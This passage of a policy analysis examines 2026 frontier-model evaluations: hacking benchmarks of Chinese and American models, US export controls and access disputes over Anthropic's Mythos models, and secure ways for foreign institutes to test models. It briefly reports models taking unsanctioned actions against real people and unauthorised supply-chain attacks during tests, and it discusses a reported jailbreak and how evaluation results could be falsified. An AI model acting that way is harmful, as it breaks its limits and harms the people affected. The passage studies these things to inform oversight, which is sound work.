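The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

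The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers put there on purpose.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and attributed the small number of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. As a result, Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than those of the other models, whose scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Even this margin may be too narrow, because all 41 tasks concern one piece of software, V8, and a model could be unusually good or bad at attacking it.

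The institutes tested the closed American models with their outer filters disabled, to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and an ordinary customer might well get more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request. American developers had to provide the versions without filters, whereas testing Kimi K3 required no such cooperation from Moonshot.

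Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July as planned. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the company claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind and probably six. UK AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as earlier open-weight models once the weights were out, but its blog posts included no such test by late October.

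### Japan's first score for GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai made that decision itself, whereas a foreign institute with the same finding could only have published a warning.

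Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 after its weights came out and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the test nearly went badly wrong. The institute used ExploitBench, which scores each task out of 16 points, and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

According to the logs, the model had never called the tool that submits an attack for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in the software around the model to keep its earlier reasoning available and tell it to use its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 had not reached it on any. The institute could not tell which setting had mattered most.

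The Japanese testers' first result made GLM-5.3, a dangerous model, look nearly harmless. They had reason to doubt it because others had already reported that the model was strong at hacking. Z.ai had published a score of about 8.70, and CAISI had measured about 9.8, although CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and Japan allowed one. CAISI takes a similar precaution with Chinese models by repeating some of the developer's published benchmarks before trusting its own set-up. When it tested GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt that Z.ai had published for maths questions; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

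A visiting evaluator would have no such reference for a closed model that nobody else had tested. The evaluator would depend on the host's engineers to explain how to run the model properly, and the host would have some incentive to leave a reassuringly low score uncorrected.

The estimated usage fees for all 41 tasks in the Japanese test came to $679, and the running time was about 74 hours. A small country would probably find it harder to find staff who can recognise a faulty result than to find the money.

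### How Washington presented the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. In a statement released with the results, he called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", concluded that "American AI dominates", and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports that he also posted the findings on X and thanked the president for the AI Action Plan. When the Kimi K3 results came out, Lutnick again presented them as proof that the United States led.

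The two institutes had measured a real gap, and the Secretary was correct about who was ahead. UK AISI used the same kind of data for a different purpose, treating the gap as the time defenders have before hacking abilities now found only in closed models become available to everyone. A host state considering whether to invite foreign testers will notice that a tester's minister can use a technical result as advertising, and governments take that objection seriously.

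The cost comparison was the easiest part of the 2025 evaluation to dispute. NIST claimed in its headline findings that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost, because one American model did similar work for 35 percent less on average. By May 2026, CAISI had found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

CAISI's cost comparison depends heavily on which American model it picks. It first removed those that did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Because this excluded expensive models, the comparison cannot show how much a customer might save by switching from one. UK AISI instead compared models of similar hacking ability and found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Both institutes counted only tasks that both of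 the models being compared solved. UK AISI cautioned that real costs might vary because its figures used the developers' advertised prices.

CAISI has responded to the suspicion that it chose benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly. In the V4 evaluation, it said it had chosen its full set of benchmarks in advance, not by their results, and promised a fuller account of its scoring method. The appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment gave some of these details, including how CAISI draws its trend lines and decides which models count as frontier models, but outsiders still cannot examine the private tests.

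In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda, although the Action Plan asked for them (Khanna 2026). The 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking included such results, but the 2026 evaluations of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not. Khanna also asked about press reports that CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports" and about the loss of two directors within months. If the press reports are correct, they would worry a host state more than a boastful press release would, because a host wants to know who decides what the evaluator publishes.

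The House Homeland Security Committee was concerned that ordinary tests might miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI took 31 days to publish its results on GLM-5.2, and the two institutes needed a week for a narrow test of Kimi K3. A three-day deadline would leave little time to find a fault like the one in Japan's first run.

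### Published sovereign models and consent

Any of these institutes could test a published sovereign model, such as LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, the way CAISI tested GLM-5.2. A country with no institute could read the results for free. The host state would have no say over the timing, the choice of tests or the wording of the press release.

These tests are not evidence that a government would agree to foreign testing. DeepSeek gave everyone permission to test its model when it published the weights, so CAISI never made a request that DeepSeek or Beijing could refuse. The developers' silence does not show that they accepted the tests either. The tests also leave out the models that matter most to the question, because a government will not publish a model it considers too sensitive for foreigners to examine.

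## How access to closed American models was granted, withdrawn and restored

In 2026 the US government decided more than once whether foreign testers could examine closed models that it had come to treat as national assets. The private companies Anthropic and OpenAI built these models, and the government neither commissioned nor owns them, so they are not sovereign models. They are the nearest substitute, though, because a government controlled a foreign safety institute's access to a closed model, and some of its officials gave their reasons.

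### Voluntary access from 2023

The leading American companies have voluntarily let the UK institute test models before release since Britain set it up in 2023. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The companies also benefit from these early tests, which have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

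At first the American and British institutes tested models in parallel, and neither government had to wait for the other. In November 2024 they published the results of their first parallel pre-release tests, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), each institute ran its own tests of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safety. Both gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. For biology, only the American results became public. In December the two institutes published similar results for OpenAI's o1.

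Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted it to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that used it to find and fix holes in their own systems. The UK institute also tested it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what such a model could do to the financial system. Any government that tested such a model early, including a foreign one, would learn which attacks were about to become possible.

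### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. In the same weeks Anthropic was offering the European Union access to Mythos after long negotiations. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls in a letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went to selected users.

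Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the Commerce Department now required a licence for any export, re-export (transfer from one foreign country to another) or domestic transfer of the two models, with financial and civil penalties for breaches. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, who lost access. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

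A British evaluator would therefore have needed an American licence to query Mythos 5, even in Anthropic's offices. Supervised testing on the owner's premises normally reassures an owner who fears losing control of a model, but it does not remove a licence requirement based on the evaluator's nationality.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm warned clients that they might break the rules indirectly, for example if an office tool used by foreign staff passed requests to Fable 5 in the background. Anthropic cut off all its customers rather than try to sort them by nationality, and called the affair a misunderstanding.

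Anthropic announced the directive and a US official confirmed it, but the reasons for it are less certain. An unnamed administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had not paused the release when the administration asked it to. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic said that the government was worried about a narrow method of getting round Fable 5's limits on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that it had sent no detailed written evidence.

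The US government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive for both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more users, including international partners. The formal ban had lasted 18 days, but the government still had a say in which foreigners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

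The European Union had lost its promised access within days of getting it. Chatham House, a London think tank, objected that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes would not better prepare the United States for a crisis such as an AI-driven financial crash, and would leave everyone with less evidence about the models. The official who spoke to Axios was worried about the few weeks when American systems were still exposed. The UK institute did test Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and in July it found that the model had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during those tests.

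### Two launches in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the Financial Times first reported that the UK institute had not tested them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, but it did not explain the decision further. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged on the record that the institute lacked access.

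Fable 5.1, the public version, was available to anyone in Britain, so the institute could have tested it as an ordinary customer. But Anthropic designed its filters to block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology, the areas where the institute most needs to know what the model can do. Anthropic rated the underlying model its strongest yet at cyber tasks.

METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests how well AI models can do AI research, had early access to the model through a programming interface for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, along with what it already knew about earlier models. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the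 final text. A government nervous about bad publicity would find those terms much easier to accept than the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum demands for embedded evaluators.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1. It rated the model's hacking ability "critical", its most serious level, and let the UK institute test the model first. The institute had access to the model with its cyber filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

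Both models were near the top of the field in hacking, so their danger can't explain why the institute saw one and not the other. The companies' relations with Washington may be a better explanation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, the two were still in a legal dispute in July, and the June directive had shut down Anthropic's best products overnight. Anthropic therefore had more reason than OpenAI to ask permission before sharing anything with a foreign government, although neither company has said that this is why they acted differently.

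The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks. By then Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, and ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's reporting in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A host can satisfy an ally without giving it a lead by granting access to a model only after the next one comes out. The ally can check its defences against the older model but gets no early warning about the newer one.

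### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

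A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also pointed out that the developers were American and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". These remarks put American testing first but did not rule out later access for Britain. The UK's early test of GPT-6 Astra could be consistent with that policy if American testers had finished with the model by then, but whether they had is not public. If they had not, the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

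Everything known about the American side of the request comes from unnamed sources. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and that the White House did not reply to either outlet. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far.

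Nobody has published a legal basis for the request, and compliance with the executive order on pre-release testing was voluntary. Officials may not have needed a legal basis, because the Commerce Department had shown three months earlier that it could take a company's main product off the market with a letter. A request from another part of the same government therefore carried some weight.

### The October reversal

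The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again share models with the UK institute before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

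Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed the change the next day, saying that the UK had worked closely with the US to keep its access. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

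Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two news reports. For Anthropic's models the gap was longer, because the company had already held back Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal. The record doesn't show why the administration changed its position. It may have decided that its systems were secure enough, that it could finish its own tests in time, or that the quarrel with an ally was doing more harm than good. British ministers have described the diplomacy, which they would naturally emphasise.

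The institute had published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra during this dispute. It got its access back 13 days later, and OpenAI gave it the next model. A tester can therefore embarrass a company and keep its access, at least when the company expects to gain from the testing. It is harder to guess how a government would react to published criticism of its own model.

### Did the November releases reach the UK first?

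The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch, according to TNW's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI published the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on 17 November.

The test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted weak route, and it follows many recommended defensive practices. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 attempts that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.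 De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer.

The median run took more than 15 hours, so the institute could complete 12 attempts in four days only by running several at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have taken almost two of those days. If the host also insists on testing first, a visiting evaluator may have too little time to test thoroughly.

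The evidence for Anthropic is thinner. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the model's system card has a section on testing by the UK institute, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The section is in the chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), not the one with the cyber results. The card was out within two days of the release, so the institute had probably tested the model beforehand. When the institute published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, it wrote that it expected to test other companies' frontier models in the future, so it had apparently not yet run its hardest hacking test on Mythos 5.2.

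| Model | Released in 2026 | Did the UK institute test it before release? | Who has confirmed this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | The institute's head acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, with cyber filters off | The institute and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not | Nobody by name; press reports cite unnamed officials |
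| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Probably, to an unknown extent | Anthropic's system card lists UK testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes, with cyber safeguards off | The institute |

### Four readings of the Mythos 5.1 episode

The commentators TNW quoted in September were reacting to one withheld model and did not yet know about the White House request or the reversal, so later events partly test what they said.

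Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, called the news "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was not serious. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The White House request two weeks later fitted this argument well, but the October reversal and the November test of GPT-6.2 Astra did not. McBride was looking two years ahead, however, and Narayan's caution about permanence suggests that the British government does not rule out losing access again.

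Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that the UK institute has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, some dangers in American models will go unnoticed if the British are kept out. This is a good argument for letting the UK test the models eventually, but a weaker one against a policy of letting American testers go first, as long as the British still have time to test before release.

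Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and the rights of creative workers, objects that access is voluntary. Newton-Rex says an institute that depends on companies offering their models "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law of this kind would help with a company that preferred not to be tested. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to British customers, so Britain could not have threatened to keep it off the market. In June, it would also have required Anthropic to do what American law forbade. Like the EU AI Office's powers, it would not reach a foreign government's model that was never on sale in Britain.

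Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that the country might get American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The officials quoted on the June directive and the September request talked about jailbreaks, American companies and insecure systems, and none mentioned speech. Byrne's explanation may describe the mood in parts of the administration, but there is no evidence that objections to Britain's speech rules drove these decisions.

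The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that the institute still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. The spokesperson added that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that countries could not deal with them alone. The suggestion that Mythos 5.1 was a one-off looked doubtful at the end of September but had become more plausible by mid-November.

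### What moved the decisions

In both June and September, the officials who gave reasons cited undefended American systems and did not accuse the British institute of planning to steal or misuse a model. Whoever first has a model that can find unknown software flaws can either repair or exploit the weaknesses in other people's systems. The Zero Energy results show that this worry is reasonable, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a carefully defended network every time. The worry fades as engineers patch the systems, which would explain why Washington asked for a delay and not a permanent ban. Each stronger model raises the worry again, so foreign testers have to wait again.

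A government would often have less to fear from foreign testing of its sovereign model. If the model trails the best American and Chinese models, an attacker could already get equal or better help elsewhere, and a foreign tester would learn little about the host's weaknesses that they could not learn from a stronger model. The exception is a specialised model such as South Korea's planned security model, particularly if its developers train it on vulnerabilities in the country's own systems.

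A host country that wants to test a model before a foreign institute does needs the capacity to do so. The United States has CAISI, and companies had also agreed to its pre-release reviews. A country with a sovereign model but no capable institute would have to forgo its own test, pay a private firm to run it, or let the foreign institute go first. Requiring the host to test first was the easiest condition for Washington to impose and for London to accept, but it would be hard to copy in the countries that most need outside help.

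A tester's nationality mattered more than their reliability. The June directive shut out every allied government and even Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company had trusted with its work. An American non-profit tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, but the British government did not. The official who defended this order of access did so mainly on the grounds that the companies were American, although American taxpayers had not paid for the models. A government that had paid for a model would feel at least as entitled to decide who gets access first.

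Trust helped Britain regain access within weeks. It had tested American models for nearly three years, had run parallel tests with the American institute and could send a minister to argue its case. ENISA needed months of talks to get access to an older model. Britain's ties did not prevent the interruption, however, and a less well-connected country would probably wait longer for a reversal. No official publicly connected the withholding of Mythos 5.1 with the UK institute's admission, four weeks earlier, that its tests had affected outsiders.

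The American case may also make access look easier than it would be for a sovereign model. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU, and both companies had let British testers in for years, partly because outside testing helps them find faults before customers do. When Washington cut off access, two large companies had reasons to want it restored. The developers of a government-sponsored model depend on that government for money, and a foreign institute may have no one in the host country pressing for the test.

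## Weight theft and ways of testing without handing over the weights

In 2026 the US government worried mainly about who would be first to learn what a new model could do. A government that has paid for its own model also has to worry about theft, because anyone who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying for the chips, data and staff that went into it.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that sharing secrets with more parties makes a leak more likely, and sorts what the British and American institutes hold by how much harm a leak could do. Thurnherr considers testing standards and software safe to share with the Network, but not weights or access to unreleased models. The two institutes might still share those with a trusted ally.

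Suppose each organisation holding a copy of the weights has a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is 2 percent with one holder, almost 10 percent with five and 18 percent with ten. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the risk differs between real holders. If a host with a well-guarded data centre sends a copy to an institute with ordinary office security, most of the risk comes from the institute.

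In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the case as an example of accidental exposure. An owner can patch or switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall leaked weights, and anyone who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

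As with early testing, the danger of weight theft is greatest for a specialised model such as South Korea's planned security model. A criminal would gain little by stealing a closed model that is less capable than the free ones, though its owner would still lose an investment.

### Four arrangements that leave the weights with the host

A visiting evaluator can test a model without its own copy of the weights. Four arrangements allow this, but each exposes something else and limits what the evaluator can see.

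| Arrangement | What the host exposes | What the evaluator can miss | Has anyone tried it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface with safeguards off | Unfiltered answers, in bulk | Anything visible only inside the model; a swapped model | Yes, the UK and US institutes, with American companies |
| Evaluators work in the host's data centre | Staff, security measures and working methods | Whatever the host chooses not to show | Apparently no foreign government institute has |
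| Host runs the evaluator's tests | Transcripts and scores | A faulty set-up, doctored transcripts, a swapped model | In part: METR relied on Anthropic's own scores for Mythos 5.1 |
| Sealed processor | Answers or scores, if the hardware is secure | Faults that show up only in transcripts, if the rules keep those sealed | Yes, Singapore's institute, with Google, in 2026 |

### Remote access with the safeguards off

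Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that querying a model and reading its answers can reveal dangerous abilities while keeping security strong. The owner can log every request and cut the evaluator off at any time. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra through this kind of access in November 2026. An evaluator that can also read the model's step-by-step reasoning can better tell a refusal from a real lack of ability.

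The host still takes some risks. A dishonest tester could use the unfiltered model to help with a cyberattack. Testers also like to have log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, to make measurements less noisy. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider can use them to work out details of the model's size and design. A host could withhold them and accept a less precise test.

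Thieves may also target the tester's login. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which thieves stole access tokens, which work like passwords, from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to take customer data from companies that used it. They also warn against leaving access open after the work ends. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, only the permissions the work needs, and logs of who did what.

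An evaluator who tests a model through a remote interface cannot examine its internal workings or be sure which model is answering, and the owner can read the questions. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### Training a rival model on the answers

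Outsiders can copy some of the abilities of a host's model without obtaining its weights. Distillation does this by training one model on another's answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large-scale automated queries. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as a kind of model theft, but note that OpenAI complained about misuse of its interface and did not allege a break-in. TNW reported that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation in September 2026.

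Safety tests also collect a model's answers. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The total is up to a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. It may grow, because the UK institute has warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A host therefore can't dismiss the distillation risk on the grounds that a test collects too little text.

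The content of those tokens matters more. Much of the text in an agent's run is text the model reads, including its own earlier steps, so the amount of new text it writes is much smaller than the total. All ten attempts also concern the same simulated network. Such transcripts would be poor material for copying a model's general knowledge or its Korean, but good for training another model to hack.

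The risk of giving an evaluator transcripts also depends on who else can query the model. At the median price, the UK institute's 12 attempts at Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000. Any company could afford as many transcripts of a publicly sold model, although the model's filters would block some requests. If only the host's ministries use a model, the evaluator's transcripts may be the only ones outside the government. The host could then cap the number of queries, let the evaluator read the transcripts only on the host's machines, or hide the model's reasoning, which would make the test somewhat less accurate.

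### Evaluators inside the host's data centre

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site testing "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". They prefer it because the owner controls everything that enters and leaves. They consider it unfeasible because governments may see visiting testers as possible spies and a threat to their sovereignty, and because AI has no international body with the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency has in nuclear matters. They suggest voluntary visits until such a body exists.

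Other industries already have routines for letting outsiders near secrets. Charnock and colleagues list background checks, escorts, rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them, and bans on connecting visitors' devices to wireless networks. Tlaie and Farrell add limits on network traffic, which work well here because weights are much larger than test results. The transcripts from ten full-length attempts at The Last Ones would take up about 4 gigabytes, whereas a model the size of K-EXAONE 2.0 takes up 750 gigabytes. If the host allowed twice the traffic needed for the transcripts, a thief who used all of it would get about 1 percent of the model.

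A traffic limit doesn't stop visiting evaluators from leaving with what they remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. For a host state, that know-how might include how its engineers cleaned their training data or where its security is weak.

Working on site also lets the evaluator's staff ask about anything odd in the logs and watch the host's engineers load the model. If the host permits it, they could study the model's internal workings without taking a copy away. But they work on the host's machines and schedule, and the host can see their questions. There is apparently no public record of a government institute testing a closed model in another country's data centre.

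### Tests that the host runs for the evaluator

The evaluator can also send its questions and code to the host, which runs them and returns the transcripts. The model never leaves the host's control and no foreigner queries it, so a nervous government would probably find this the easiest arrangement to accept. The evaluator takes on more of the risk because it has to reveal its test.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research finding strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. It also cites work showing that leaks inflate scores, especially in larger models. On a test of dangerous knowledge, an inflated score would err on the side of caution, but a host could also train its model to refuse those exact questions, making it look safer than it is. The evaluator can ask the host to promise not to store the questions, but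 cannot verify that the host has kept its word.

Honest mistakes are also harder to find when an evaluator receives only finished transcripts from a closed model. Japan's testers could correct their first score for GLM-5.3 because they had their own logs and other people's results.

### Checking the host's transcripts

An evaluator that suspects cheating can ask to re-run some of the questions itself, for example through a supervised remote connection. Suppose the host has falsified a share f of the transcripts, and the evaluator picks k of them at random from a large set. Each pick misses the falsified ones with probability 1 − f, so all k picks miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

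1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 5 percent and k at 60, the chance is about 95 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes roughly 3/f re-runs.

| Share of transcripts falsified, % | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 1 | 299 |

Suppose a model answers 83 percent of 1,000 questions about dangerous viruses correctly, and the evaluator's alarm threshold is 80 percent. To report 79 percent, the host must change 40 right answers to wrong ones, which is 4 percent of the transcripts. The evaluator would need to re-run 74 random questions for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. But a host that wants its model to look harmless has no reason to fake successes, so the evaluator can re-run only the reported failures. Of those 210 failures, 40 would be false, or 19 percent, so about 15 re-runs would give the same chance.

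Long tests are harder to check because they contain few attempts. If the host falsifies one of ten attempts at a hacking exercise, an evaluator that re-runs three of them has only a 30 percent chance of picking the falsified one. To be 95 percent sure of picking it, the evaluator would have to re-run all ten, which is as much work as running the test itself.

Randomness causes a more serious problem. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an honestly reported failure can become a success on the second try. One mismatch therefore proves nothing, and the evaluator has to compare success rates. If a model succeeds about 80 percent of the time, a rate measured over 60 re-runs has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 5 points, which is enough to hide the 4-point lie in the virus example. The evaluator would need about 400 re-runs before a 4-point gap was twice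 the standard error.

The host can remove most of the randomness by recording the settings and the random seed, the number that determines the model's chance choices. An evaluator with the weights could also calculate how likely the model was to produce a given transcript, and a doctored passage would tend to look improbable. Trask and colleagues list such checks among the reasons evaluators ask for weights, which this host wanted to avoid handing over.

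Re-running a test, however many times, does not help if the host has substituted another model. The host could use the same weaker or more docile version for the original test and the re-runs, and every transcript would match because the host had not altered any of them.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, can help detect whether one model has been substituted for another. Changing even one weight changes the string completely, and nobody can recover the weights from it. Tlaie and Farrell recommend comparing hashes before a test begins, to prevent an owner from substituting a "sanitized" model. If the host also published the hash at the time of testing, an inspector could later check whether the host's ministries were using the same version.

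A hash identifies the file it was calculated from, which may not be the file that answered the questions. The host could hash its real model and provide a different one for testing. A hash of the weights also leaves out the instructions, filters and tools around the model, so the parties would need to fingerprint those as well. *Secure AI infrastructure*, a UK government call for information, asks industry for help with ways to verify that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

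### Sealed processors

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The manufacturer puts secret keys into each chip, and the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It can also sign a report, called an attestation, that contains hashes of the software running inside. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other can use an enclave for a test:

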